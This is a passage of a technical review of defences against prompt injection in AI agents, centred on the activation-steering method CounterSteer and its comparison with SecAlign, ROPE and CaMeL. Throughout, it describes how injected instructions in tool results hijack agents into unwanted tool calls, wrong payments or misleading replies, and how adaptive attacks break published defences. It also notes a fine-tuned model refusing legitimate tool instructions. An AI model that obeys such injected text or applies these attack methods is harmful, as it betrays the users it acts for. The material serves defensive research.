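Researchers can also translate a direction from one model's space into another's. Pinto cites a study by Agarwal that did this for every ordered pair of five models. The translated direction succeeded in 71% of tests when Agarwal used the best strength for each pair, but the average effect at a fixed strength was slightly negative. Picking the best of several noisy results inflates the success rate.

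Models differ in what makes them obey injected instructions. Steering along the role axis affected obedience in gpt-oss-20b but not in Qwen3-30B. Across Russinovich's five models and their held-out test sets, attack success without a defense ranged from 21% to 100%.

Within one model, however, a direction can work for a level of claimed authority that was missing from the data used to fit it. Russinovich's current procedure leaves one level out of the final fit. He fitted the deployed direction for gpt-oss-20b before adopting that rule, but the defence worked about as well when he refitted the direction without one level. A new model needs its own direction, layers and dose, but the fitting data doesn't have to include every claim an attacker might make.

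### What to re-test, and what a refit costs

If the model changes, the defender has to repeat the whole procedure, including the test that adding the direction increases obedience. If only the tools or the type of content change, the existing direction may still work, but success on old attacks is no evidence that it does. When an agent starts reading calendar entries, for example, the defender has to test it with attacks planted in calendar entries, and with harmless entries to check that it can still use them. The defender can also fit a new direction on that content. If the new direction blocks far more attacks than the old one, the old one doesn't work well on the new source.

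The test tasks should be as long as the real ones, with results reported separately by number of steps. On its own, Yu and colleagues' overall rate of 54.2% at layer 24 would not have shown the near-total failure in the longest runs. The dose needs to be swept again in the full agent, because Pinto's midpoints shifted even when the model, the vector and the requests stayed the same.

Changes to the sampling settings seem less risky. Yu and colleagues raised the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, from 0 to 0.7. Without the edit, the attack success rate on artificial prompts rose from 46.0% to 52.1%. The edit still lowered the rate by 20 to 22 percentage points. But they recommend validating again after any change to the model, the chat template or the surrounding system.

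Computing time is a small part of the work. Yu and colleagues used about 80 GPU-hours for all their reported experiments, and Russinovich's full procedure took a day for Llama-3.1-8B. Collecting the runs can be harder. The table shows how the size of the fitting set affected the Slack direction.

| Runs used for fitting | Similarity to the direction from all 240 | Fall in attack success | Loss of utility |
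|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.45 | 2.1 points | 5.2 points |
| 16 | 0.68 | 5.4 points | 2.8 points |
| 32 | 0.85 | 9.8 points | 1.8 points |
| 64 | 0.93 | 11.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 240 | 1.00 | 13.4 points | 1.6 points |

A direction fitted on eight runs reduced utility more than it improved security. Fitting on 64 runs gives the defender most of the benefit, but some of those runs must be successful attacks. If half must be, the defender needs 32 successes, which takes about 90 attempts on a model that obeys 35% of attacks and about 1,600 on one that obeys only 2%. Refitting therefore takes the most attempts on the models that resist injections best.

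## What does steering cost in ordinary capability?

Steering a tool result can make an agent worse at using the information in it. In Russinovich's main AgentDojo runs, the agent lost at most about 7% of ordinary tasks, but the loss can be larger when the agent has to compare, rewrite or reason about retrieved text. Much of the loss seems to come from the size of the edit rather than its direction. Whether the protection is worth the loss depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm a hijack does.

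### Test questions inside a tool result

CounterSteer doesn't affect a prompt without a tool result, so standard benchmarks run in the usual way can't show whether it reduces capability. Russinovich ran three of them on gpt-oss-20b only to check his software, and the scores were identical with and without steering. He then wrapped each question in a tool result so that the steering would apply.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Items | Without steering | With steering |
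|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 250 | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 500 | 81.0% | 70.2% |
| IFEval | Instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit | 250 | 67.2% | 52.0% |

The maths result shows that the model could still read a steered text and calculate with the numbers in it. To find out why the MMLU score fell, Russinovich moved the correct answer to each of the four positions. Steering made no significant difference when the correct answer came first, but it lowered the score by 8.8, 12.0 and 9.2 points when the answer came second, third and fourth.

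The model therefore still understood the questions but had trouble comparing the options. In roughly half of the failures it chose a wrong letter, tending toward the first option. In the rest it kept quoting the question until it ran out of tokens. Agents don't normally receive exam questions through a tool, but picking the best of five hotels from a search result is a similar task.

### Activations outside their usual range

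A model's later layers learned to process the activations that its earlier layers normally produce. A large edit gives them input unlike anything in training, which can degrade the output in ways unrelated to the edit's purpose. The endless quoting on MMLU looks like this kind of breakdown.

CounterSteer's edit is large. On gpt-oss-20b, it subtracts about eight standard deviations along the steering direction at each of three layers. If the values followed a bell curve, fewer than one in a trillion would lie that far below the average. The figure of eight somewhat overstates the shift, because the standard deviation describes averages over whole commands, which vary less than single tokens.

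An edit can also change the output when two choices were almost equally likely. In one comparison on gpt-oss-20b, steering broke eight ordinary AgentDojo tasks. In three of them, the model wrote a narrow non-breaking space where the checker required an ordinary one. That character appeared in 34 to 36% of unsteered runs and 36 to 41% of steered runs, so steering changed which tasks failed because of it but barely changed how often it appeared.

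### Instructions that the user wants followed

A direction for obedience may also encode information the agent needs. For example, a user might ask the agent to list every request in Bob's email, or to install a program by following its setup guide. Both tasks require the agent to recognise instructions in retrieved text, and the second also requires it to carry them out.

The 15.2-point drop on IFEval reflects some loss of ordinary capability, but part of it is the defence working as designed. IFEval's test items are instructions, and Russinovich placed them inside a tool result, where the defence is meant to make instructions less effective. In this test, however, the user wants the model to follow them.

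AgentDojo's 36 cases of delegated authority show the same effect. Gpt-oss-20b carried out the attacker's goal in 29 of them without steering and in 14 with it. Steering therefore makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the text it reads, even when the user has asked it to. An agent that works through checklists in shared documents would probably skip some legitimate steps and still follow some that an attacker planted.

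### Drift in summaries

AgentDojo's checkers can miss a summary that leaves out a fact. Russinovich checked for such omissions separately by having GPT-5.4 compare each steered reply with the unsteered reply to the same clean input. The replies weren't labeled as steered or unsteered, and the majority of three votes decided whether they were equivalent.

Two runs of an unmodified model can also produce different summaries. To measure this regeneration noise, Russinovich reran the same prompts with no defence and had the judge score those replies too. The table shows the share of replies that the judge called equivalent to the reference.

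| Condition | gpt-oss-20b, web pages | gpt-oss-20b, tool logs | Qwen3-30B, web pages | Qwen3-30B, tool logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun with no defence | 46.2% | 63.7% | 46.2% | 40.0% |
| CounterSteer | 38.5% | 52.5% | 34.6% | 33.3% |
| Spotlighting | 44.2% | 62.5% | 46.2% | 35.6% |
| Reminder | 42.3% | 60.0% | 36.5% | 34.4% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 61.3% | 0% | 36.7% |

In the first column, 38.5% of steered replies passed the test, but more than half of the plain reruns also failed it, so steering does not account for all of the failures. Over all 274 pairs, steered replies scored about 7 to 9 points below the reruns, and this gap is the loss due to steering. The true loss may be larger, because the reruns came from separate processes, which adds small numerical differences, while the steered replies came from the same process as their references.

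In a validation test, the judge rejected about a quarter of the pairs that another checker had accepted, always over cosmetic wording. But Russinovich read steered replies himself and confirmed that some had lost facts. PIGuard did far worse on web pages because it flagged and deleted every clean page.

Steering did not damage the structured arguments of tool calls in the same way. On the web-page tests, the steered models' arguments matched the reference exactly in 75% of cases on gpt-oss-20b and 65% on Qwen3-30B, compared with 71% and 56% for the reruns. An agent that files expenses from receipts may therefore lose less capability than one that writes briefings.

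Steering reduces ordinary capability more on harder tasks. On AgentDyn, GLM-4.5-Air kept only 78.8% of its benign utility, and gpt-oss-20b kept about 90%. The total for gpt-oss-20b includes some tasks it completed only with steering. Of the tasks it had completed without steering, it still completed only about 83%.

### Security by leaving text out

An agent can also avoid an injection by ignoring the text that contains it. If the user asks for a French translation of Bob's email, and the agent translates the meeting proposal but drops the planted command, it has resisted the attack but returned an incomplete translation. Neither attack success rates nor Russinovich's capability guard can distinguish that translation from a complete one.

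*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that separates the two outcomes. In one example, the model has to list every university in a document into which an attacker has inserted the question "What state is Stanford University in?" If the reply contains "California", the model obeyed the question. If the list includes Stanford, the model processed the question as data, and if Stanford is missing, it ignored the text.

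None of the 48 combinations of models, defences and reasoning settings tested on 1,168 examples scored well on both security and fidelity. On Llama-3.1-8B, two secure defences, SecAlign and DefensiveTokens, behaved differently. SecAlign fine-tunes the model, while DefensiveTokens adds specially trained tokens to its input.

| Defence | Obeyed | Ignored | Processed as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
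| SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |

The rows needn't add up to 100%, because a reply can both obey the question and process it. Attack success rates are almost equal under the two defences, but SecAlign made the model process more of the inserted text correctly than before, while DefensiveTokens made it ignore more than half.

The problem also appeared in 252 agent scenarios, where the inserted text was in tool results. The 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model resisted 98.0% of the attacks but ignored the text in 68.3% of cases. The ordinary Llama-3.3-70B resisted 72.2% and ignored the text in 56.0%, so the defence is only partly responsible.

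None of the defences in the study steers activations. CounterSteer leaves Bob's whole message in the input, which should help, but nobody has published its score on this benchmark. Hermon and colleagues reduced omissions by training the smaller SecAlign model further to prefer processing text over ignoring it. On an editing task left out of that training, omissions fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and the model still obeyed fewer than 1% of the insertions.

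### A smaller dose or a better direction

Reducing the steering strength is the simplest way to limit the loss of capability. Russinovich measured the tradeoff between capability and defense on AgentDojo for gpt-oss-20b, using the same steering direction at every strength.

| Dose | Compromise rate | Benign utility, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 100% |
| 3 | 31.1% | 92.2% |
| 4.12 | 24.9% | 86.3% |
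| 5.5 | 14.7% | 86.3% |
| 6.7 | 10.7% | 84.3% |
| 8.06 (deployed) | 8.5% | 82.0% |

The unusual space and dash characters count as errors in these utility figures because the transcripts needed to correct for them no longer exist for the middle doses. This is the main reason the last row shows 82.0% while the official run shows 94.4% after correction. Small differences between rows can be due to a single task.

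Utility loss and protection rise roughly together as the dose increases. At a dose of 3, the agent shows 43% of the final utility loss and 42% of the final protection. No dose gives strong protection with almost no utility loss, although 5.5 is a reasonable choice for someone who will accept more attacks succeeding.

On Qwen3-30B, the loss in ordinary capability rose from 5.4 percentage points at a dose of 12 to 19.6 at a dose of 14, so a defender can't estimate the loss at a stronger dose by extrapolating linearly from weaker ones.

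A defender could instead keep the dose and look for a direction that carries less useful information. Russinovich's results with random directions suggest that this would recover little of the lost utility. In an earlier AgentDojo run with a shorter output limit, the fitted direction lowered gpt-oss-20b's benign utility by 14.5 points, while two random directions of the same size lowered it by 21.8 and 27.3 points.

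Random directions reduced capability at least as much as the fitted direction did. If useful information mixed into the fitted direction caused most of the loss, random directions should have reduced capability less, because they would contain little of that information. The test shows that an edit of this size can substantially reduce capability whatever its direction. It does not show that the fitted direction does less damage than a random one, because it included only two random directions and the differences could be due to chance (p = 0.42 and 0.09).

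Russinovich concludes that the dose matters more than refining the direction. A better direction could still help if it blocked the same attacks at a smaller dose. Defenders should therefore compare candidate directions by how many attacks each one blocks for the same loss of utility, since comparing them at the same dose would hide this advantage. Gates and null-space constraints also reduce the loss of utility, by applying little of the edit to harmless text.

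### When an edit changes the tool call

Experiments in 2026 show that steering can change which tool a model calls, so a steering defence could accidentally make an agent call the wrong one. This could do more harm than a slightly worse summary, because the agent might delete a file or send a message to a stranger.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, averaged a model's activations over two or three requests for each tool. They subtracted one tool's average from another's to get a direction, such as from the weather tool to the search tool, then added it once, at the last token of a new request. Across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, this switched the call to the chosen tool in 56 to 78% of pairs. Without steering, the models named that tool in at most 1%.

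The method was less precise on ToolBench, a collection of real programming interfaces. It produced the intended tool in only 23 to 37% of pairs, and often produced a different tool from the right domain.

As Wu and colleagues increased the dose, the activations changed gradually but the tool call switched abruptly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the calendar tool scores 5.0 and the email tool 4.7. An edit that raises the email tool's relative score by 0.2 doesn't change the call, but an increase of 0.4 makes the agent call the email tool. A defence can therefore look harmless in most tests and still occasionally cause a wrong call when two tools have close scores.

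*Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* showed that steering can also change whether an agent calls any tool. In *ASA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a steering direction for tool calls on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adding the direction raised the average probability of the tokens that signal a tool call by 5.5 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the probability by the same amount. A random direction changed the probability by only 0.2 points.

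Hijacked runs contain a tool call that resisted runs lack, so a behavioural direction could include a general tendency to call tools. Subtracting that direction might also stop legitimate calls.

There are reasons to think the danger is limited. Random directions switched at most 3 of the 210 tool pairs that Wu and colleagues tested, so an edit probably has to point toward another tool to cause a switch. Wu and colleagues also edited the token just before the call, whereas CounterSteer edits the tokens of the tool result, which come earlier. In Russinovich's web-page tests, steered models reproduced tool arguments at least as accurately as plain reruns. But those tasks were short, and in a long task a single wrong call can spoil all the work that follows.

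### Side effects on safety

Steering for one behaviour can change others that seem unrelated. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six chat models with vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness. They measured how often the models answered harmful requests, both as written and with two simple jailbreaks.

Most vectors changed the success rate of harmful requests by less than 15 percentage points without a jailbreak, but the changes were much larger with one, ranging from a 50-point decrease to a 57-point increase. In the paper's main example, Qwen2.5-14B answered 4% of harmful requests without steering, 42% when steered toward self-awareness, and 80% with both that steering and a jailbreak.

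The cosine similarity between a trait's vector and the model's refusal direction predicted how the vector affected jailbreaks, while the trait's meaning did not reliably do so. Vectors that pointed against the refusal direction made jailbreaks more successful, and vectors that pointed along it made them less so. In five of the six models, the correlation between this similarity and the change in jailbreak success was between −0.92 and −0.95. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, showed no such link.

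Removing a vector's projection onto the refusal direction before use consistently reduced the side effect. This is better evidence that the overlap causes the side effect than the correlation alone. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) also finds that the harmful part of a vector can be separated from the useful part, but that removing one known direction isn't enough to do it reliably.

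CounterSteer should be less exposed to this problem because it does not edit the user's request or the model's reply. The reply still draws on the edited tool results, though, and Russinovich does not report whether steering changes how often the agent refuses harmful requests. The edit could make the agent less safe if it opposes refusal, or make it turn down ordinary requests if it strengthens refusal. A defender could check how similar the planned edit is to the refusal direction, then test refusals with a tool result in the input. *SteeringSafety* (2025) tests more broadly, measuring how steering for one purpose affects behaviour from nine safety perspectives.

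These side effects would be easier to accept if steering clearly outperformed simpler methods. Li, Fastowski and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, as a reason to doubt that steering generally beats simple prompting. But on gpt-oss-20b, Russinovich's defensive prompts let through at least three times as many injection attacks as CounterSteer at similar benign utility.

### When the trade is worth making

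This example again assumes that an agent handles 10,000 tasks, 10 of them attacked, and that it would complete every ordinary task without a defence. These assumptions are not measurements of real traffic. With CounterSteer on gpt-oss-20b, the 5.6% loss of benign utility would make the agent fail about 559 ordinary tasks, while the edit would prevent 10 × (0.475 − 0.079) ≈ 4 hijacks.

With steering, the agent completes about 141 fewer ordinary tasks for each hijack it avoids. That tradeoff is worthwhile if a hijack means a stolen mailbox or a fraudulent payment, but not if it means one unwanted calendar entry.

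More generally, let p be the share of tasks with an attack, H the cost of a hijack and L the cost of a lost task. Steering is worthwhile when

p × 0.396 × H > (1 − p) × 0.056 × L,

which is the same as

p > 0.056L / (0.056L + 0.396H).

Hermon and colleagues derive a rule of the same form for a filter that must either keep or delete a suspicious passage. For steering, the formula gives these break-even points:

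| Cost of one hijack, in lost tasks | Steer if attacks exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,240 in 10,000 tasks |
| 10 | 139 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 14 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 in 10,000 |

Some lost tasks are also more serious than others. If the agent reports the failure, the user can try again, perhaps with steering switched off for a trusted document. But if it returns a summary with a missing fact, the user may not notice until the mistake has caused harm.

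The 5.6% loss is uncertain because it represents only about three tasks out of roughly 55. A standard 95% interval for three losses in 55 runs from about 2% to 15%, which would mean losing between about 50 and 375 tasks for each hijack prevented.

The tradeoff between lost tasks and prevented hijacks can vary even more with the model and the kind of work. GLM-4.5-Air lost no utility on AgentDojo, but its results on AgentDyn imply about 2,100 lost tasks for 0.9 prevented hijacks, or nearly 2,400 lost tasks per prevented hijack. Raising the dose can have a similar ratio. On Qwen3-30B, going from 12 to 14 would lose about 1,400 more tasks and prevent only 0.6 more hijacks, so the higher dose makes sense only for an agent whose mistakes would be extremely harmful.

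## Which attacks still succeed, and what stops them?

CounterSteer blocks most attempts to make an agent call a tool the user never asked for, even when an automated attacker adapts the injected text to the defence. It is much weaker when the attacker only changes an argument of a legitimate call, and it isn't designed for cases where the user has told the agent to obey a document. Fine-tuning the model and checking its tool calls can stop some of these remaining attacks, but both have drawbacks, and neither has been tested in combination with steering.

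### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

For most defences, the reported success comes from tests against a fixed list of injections. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. On AgentDojo, as few as 1% of the fixed attacks had succeeded against spotlighting and the prompt sandwich, but more than 95% of the adapted ones did.

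Attacks still succeed partly because developers often use known attacks to design or train defences. The public collections of these attacks are small, so a defence can learn their peculiarities instead of what makes an injection work. An attacker can also keep trying. If a defence stops 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

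The result also depends on whether the attacker can see the model's weights, the probabilities of its outputs, or only its final replies. Nasr and colleagues assume plenty of computing power in every case, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how long it takes to break. People were their most effective attackers. On a subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, while the more than 500 entrants in an online contest collectively succeeded in all of them.

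None of the 12 defences edits activations during inference, so these results don't measure how well steering resists attacks. The most similar defence is Circuit Breakers, which retrains a model's internal representations to resist jailbreaks, and the adaptive attack on it succeeded every time.

### CounterSteer against an attacker that adapts

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker whose only feedback is whether each attempt succeeded. It has a small budget, no access to the model's weights and no information about which defence is running. On GPT-4o-mini, the filter PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of AutoDojo's. In a different setup, Nasr and colleagues reached a 71% success rate against the same filter, using its confidence scores as feedback.

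Russinovich ran AutoDojo for six rounds against CounterSteer and competing defenses. Each success rate below averages the attacker's best attempt over 36 combinations of workspace, attacker's goal and injection point. The last column gives benign utility on gpt-oss-20b.

| Defence | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B | Llama-3.1-8B | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.673 | 0.730 | 0.377 | 100% |
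| CounterSteer | 0.175 | 0.188 | 0.307 | 90.6% |
| AGRI | 0.143 | 0.411 | – | 78.0% |
| SecAlign | 0.160 | – | – | 90.4% |
| DeBERTa filter | 0.146 | – | – | 47.2% |
| PIGuard | 0.166 | 0.360 | – | 58.2% |
| CachePrune | 0.305 | 0.558 | 0.252 | 88.7% |
| Reminder | 0.473 | – | – | 88.7% |
| Prompt sandwich | 0.489 | – | – | 88.2% |
| PromptGuard-2 | 0.527 | 0.670 | 0.369 | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 0.585 | – | – | 92.5% |

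CounterSteer cut attack success by about 74% on gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. On gpt-oss-20b, the defences with slightly lower attack success rates either reduced utility more or, in SecAlign's case, required retraining the model. AutoDojo's four fixed starting attacks had a success rate of 0.147 against CounterSteer. Adaptively rewriting them added only 0.028, compared with about 0.07 against each of the two strongest competing defences.

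Much of the remaining attack success was in the banking workspace, where the rate fell only from 0.850 to 0.458. Users there often ask the agent to make whatever payment a document specifies. The most successful attack supplied false data instead of giving an order, so an edit that weakens commands has little to act on.

On Llama-3.1-8B, CounterSteer reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks by less than a fifth, although it had halved the compromise rate for fixed attacks. CachePrune lowered the adaptive rate to 0.252, so a larger reduction was possible, even though Russinovich considers the undefended rate on this model too low to distinguish the defences. There is therefore good evidence that CounterSteer resists adaptive attacks on two models, but little on Llama-3.1-8B.

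### When the attacker has the vector

An attacker with the model's weights can calculate how small changes to a text affect the output and use this to search for better attacks. Russinovich gave such an attacker the exact steering vector and dose for gpt-oss-20b, and allowed up to 500 search steps on each of 52 samples. Two attacks succeeded (3.8%, 95% interval 1.1% to 13.0%). One of them worked only when the defence was on, so the search had found a text specific to the steered model.

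He also simulated an attacker who rebuilds the vector by following the published procedure. The rebuilt vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.975 to the original, but none of 12 attacks optimised against it worked on the real defence. Five of those attacks succeeded on the undefended model.

These results show that CounterSteer doesn't depend on keeping its vector secret. They are weaker evidence that it can withstand a determined attacker, because the search for attack texts may have been weak. Without the defence, the texts optimised against the exact vector succeeded on 22 of 52 samples, while the original injections succeeded on 26. Nasr and colleagues find this kind of search unreliable on language models and generally recommend methods that rewrite the text directly. Anyone who downloads a shared steering vector has to trust its source, because someone could alter a vector to make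 a model less safe.

### Replayed human attacks and missing tests

None of the 2,052 attacks that Russinovich replayed from the LLMail-Inject contest succeeded against CounterSteer on gpt-oss-20b. Only 128 of them had worked on that model without a defence, so only those 128 test CounterSteer. Zero successes in 128 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. On Qwen3-30B, 117 of 1,537 replayed attacks worked without the defence and none worked with it.

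The contestants had adapted their attacks to other models and defences, and no human attackers have worked against CounterSteer live. This is probably the most important missing test, given how much better people did than automated search in the study by Nasr and colleagues. Russinovich lists others:

- AutoDojo with more than six rounds.
- Open-ended attacks unlike the wordings used to fit the direction.
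- Text designed to register only weakly along the steering direction.
- Any adaptive attack on Gemma-4-31B or GLM-4.5-Air.

His gradient attacks on Qwen3-30B were inconclusive, since 16 samples are too few to rule out a success rate of about 21%. The reductions that Yu and colleagues report with their fixed directions also don't show whether adaptive attacks would succeed, because their attacks are non-adaptive unless they state otherwise.

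### An attack that changes only an argument

Russinovich tested parameter manipulation, such as getting the agent to attach the wrong file, on 18 samples, trying 24 wordings on each. In the table, a sample counts as compromised if at least one wording worked.

| Defence on gpt-oss-20b | Samples compromised | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 18 | 70.8% |
| Spotlighting | 18 of 18 | 59.5% |
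| CachePrune | 17 of 18 | 60.4% |
| CounterSteer | 13 of 18 | 30.3% |
| SecAlign | 1 of 18 | 0.2% |

CounterSteer more than halved the success rate of individual attempts, but an attacker who could try all 24 wordings still compromised 72% of samples. When the attacker instead tried to make the agent call a new tool, trying 24 wordings compromised 3 of 18 samples, and 0.7% of individual attempts succeeded.

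The gap between fixed and adaptive results is large even for the same defence and type of attack. On a fixed set of web pages, CounterSteer cut parameter manipulation on gpt-oss-20b by 86%, to 13.5%. The two tests use different samples and count success differently, but a defender who saw only the fixed result would expect far more protection than CounterSteer provided against the adaptive search.

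The wording of the data used to fit the direction explains some of the weakness, because the direction can miss commands that succeed without sounding firm. Steering cut the success of commands that claimed authority by 65 to 79%, but that of bare instructions by only 34%.

### Where the model settles on the argument

Russinovich used linear probes to test when the model's activations predict that it will adopt the attacker's value. On the injected text, the probes had an AUROC of 0.527, barely better than chance. Between that text and the start of the reply, they scored 0.447 to 0.526. Once the model was writing the argument, they scored 0.824 to 0.903.

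The transcripts suggest that the model quotes the injected sentence in its own reasoning and then adopts it, typically writing the attacker's value about 1,300 characters into its output. The quotation enters the sequence as new tokens, which CounterSteer doesn't steer. This account fits the results from CachePrune, where the injected text had no calculated influence on the first token of the reply and the first difference appeared 4 to 36 tokens into the reasoning.

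Steering while the model writes the argument, where the probes work best, made little difference. Russinovich steered at every generated token, using the largest dose that left the agent able to work. Attacks succeeded in 4 of 65 cases, compared with 5 of 65 without the extra steering. When he combined it with the usual edit and repeated the search, the attacker still compromised 11 of 18 samples. The signal at that point probably reflects a choice the model has already made.

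The injected text may still carry a trace of the decision, because a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form. The finding also may not hold for every model. On fixed web-page attacks, editing the tool result cut parameter manipulation from 96.2% to 3.8% on Gemma-4-31B and from 80.8% to 1.9% on GLM-4.5-Air. Repeating the 24-wording search on those two models would show whether they resist it or the fixed attacks were too easy.

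### Training the model to prefer the user's task

SecAlign, the only defence in the table that withstood the search, changes the model's weights through preference training. The model is shown pairs of replies to the same input and learns to favour the one that carries out the user's task over the one that follows the injection. Russinovich trained gpt-oss-20b on 8,640 such pairs.

The one compromised sample was close to a false alarm. The model quoted the planted text in an email the user had asked for, but its reasoning showed no sign that it had adopted the instruction. The search used the same families of wording as the training pairs, so the result shows that training can stop parameter manipulation in familiar forms but provides little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

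Russinovich's version may not hold up against a stronger attack. Nasr and colleagues attacked Meta SecAlign, a released model trained in a similar way. Only 2% of fixed AgentDojo attacks had succeeded against it, but 96% of their adaptive ones did. Their search was stronger than AutoDojo's six rounds and the model was different, so the 96% figure doesn't transfer directly to Russinovich's version. Still, the 1 of 18 result doesn't guarantee that his version would resist a patient attacker.

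The trained model completed 90.4% as many ordinary tasks as the original. It failed six, and in two of them it refused legitimate instructions that came through a tool. The developer also has to train and maintain a separate version of every model. Hermon and colleagues found that SecAlign can also make a model leave out parts of a text.

Other methods build the separation between instructions and data into the model more directly. Activation consistency training teaches a model to keep its activations similar when someone adds misleading text to a prompt. Instructional segment embedding and ASIDE change how the model represents tokens according to their role. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data tokens into a separate subspace, so they differ from instruction tokens before the first layer processes them. Russinovich describes ASIDE as the closest analogue to CounterSteer among these methods,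 but his comparison doesn't include it. All three methods change the model itself, so an operator can't simply switch them on for a model already in use.

### Checking where an argument came from

Software outside the model can also limit the damage after an injection has worked. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) checks where the values in a tool call came from before the call runs. It covers calls that change something or send data out, and it needs no access to activations, so it also works with closed models.

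Before the agent starts, a language model called the router reads the user's request and trusted account details, but no tool results. It chooses a rule for each sensitive parameter, such as the recipient of a payment. Depending on the rule, the value must appear in

- the user's request or identity,
- the request or content from an authenticated source that the user named, or
- the request or the user's own protected records, such as past orders.

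The router can also fix a parameter to particular values or leave it unrestricted. As the agent works, ordinary code labels each piece of retrieved content by its source. A call goes ahead only if

x_p ∈ A_p for every sensitive parameter p,

where x_p is the proposed value and A_p is the set of values that the rule accepts at that point.

When the user asks for a summary of the day's email, a suitable rule is that the recipient of any outgoing message must come from that request. The outside address in Bob's command appears only in his email, so ROPE blocks the forwarding call. Rewording the command doesn't change the set of accepted values, because the router never reads Bob's email and the labelling code labels it by sender rather than content.

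Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker can write never reaches a parameter protected by one of the three origin rules. The proof assumes that the platform accurately records who wrote what, that the list of dangerous tools and parameters is complete, and that attackers cannot get their own values into the user's protected records, including through the agent's earlier calls.

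They tested several policies with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, the benchmark with harder, open-ended tasks.

| Accepted values | Clean tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Only those in the request | 18.3% | 0.0% |
| Fixed default rule for each parameter | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Rules chosen for each task (ROPE) | 36.7% | 0.3% |
| Anything in the environment | 35.0% | 30.6% |
| No defence | 46.7% | 49.6% |

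Choosing the rules for each task was almost as secure as the strictest policy and doubled the number of completed tasks. AutoDojo barely improved on the fixed attacks, and attacks spread over several steps never succeeded. The same lead researcher developed AutoDojo and ROPE, so an independent attack would be a useful check.

With ROPE, this agent still failed about a fifth of the tasks it could otherwise complete. ROPE also needs a capable router, and these tests used Claude Opus 4.8. Cheaper routers let through up to 5.8% of attacks. Preventing them from loosening the default rules reduced that to zero, but the agent then completed only 15.0 to 18.3% of tasks.

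Across all tests with fixed attacks, 51 got past ROPE. In 23 of these, the agent gave the user a misleading reply, which required no harmful tool call. In 21, it put harmful content into a message to a legitimate recipient. ROPE can therefore stop Bob from changing where a payment goes, but it can't check the free text of an email or a number the agent calculates.

### When the user hands over authority

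The remaining seven attacks exploited delegated authority. For example, a user may ask the agent to pay a bill according to the instructions on it. If an attacker changes the account number on the bill, the agent does what its user asked and pays the wrong person.

Steering is poorly suited to stopping attacks that exploit authority the user has delegated. Russinovich found that the signal CounterSteer subtracts is weak or absent when the user has really granted that authority, though merely mentioning instructions doesn't weaken it. Preference training doesn't solve the problem either. In a comparison on 180 AgentDojo cases, 12 attacks got past CounterSteer and nine got past SecAlign, which uses preference training. All of these attacks involved delegated authority. In their AutoDojo tests, Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action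 and deferred to whatever the content said.

ROPE can help if the user names a source that the platform can authenticate. When a user asked an agent to update a code repository by following John's emailed instructions, ROPE let it finish because the mail system could confirm that John had sent them. But authentication doesn't show whether the sender is honest. If the user says to do whatever Bob asks, Bob becomes an accepted source, and the address in his planted command may pass the check.

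An ordinary bill has no authenticated author, so ROPE refuses to take the account number from it even when the bill is genuine. This was its main drawback in tests without attacks. Of 411 runs, 96 failed after ROPE refused a call, and in 83 of those the legitimate value appeared only in text that an attacker could have written. The user can avoid the refusal by putting the account number in the request, but that means doing part of the agent's work.

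CounterSteer doesn't edit text that the user pastes into a request, and ROPE has a similar gap. ROPE accepts everything in the request as coming from the user, so it would trust the address in a pasted copy of Bob's email. If the interface kept pasted text in a separate, marked span, both defences could distinguish it from what the user typed. Russinovich expects his method to extend to such spans but hasn't tested it.

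### Fixing the plan in advance

CaMeL, an earlier system, restricts the agent further. It turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any untrusted content, and records the source of each value the program handles. This approach, called control-flow isolation, stops an email from adding a new step, such as forwarding the inbox.

The agent then has trouble with tasks whose steps depend on what it reads. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn with any of four models. That benchmark requires agents to change their plans as they go, so the result doesn't show how CaMeL would do on routine work with predictable steps. Control-flow isolation also isn't meant to stop attacks that supply false data without changing the steps, like the most successful attack in AutoDojo's banking workspace.

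### Steering combined with an origin check

Russinovich recommends using CounterSteer with ROPE where the arguments of tool calls matter, but he hasn't tested the two together. They act at different points, which is a reason to expect a benefit from combining them. ROPE could block a changed account number that steering misses. ROPE doesn't check the agent's replies, but steering might stop some of the injections that would make a reply misleading.

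The separate results for steering and ROPE are not enough to predict how many attacks the two would stop together, or how many tasks the agent would lose. Both have trouble with delegated authority, so some attacks would probably get past both. The agent could also lose more tasks than with either defence alone, because ROPE requires exact matches and steering changes the wording of free text. ROPE already refused calls in 10 clean runs, mostly because the agent had reworded a phrase such as an event title, and steering could make such refusals more common.
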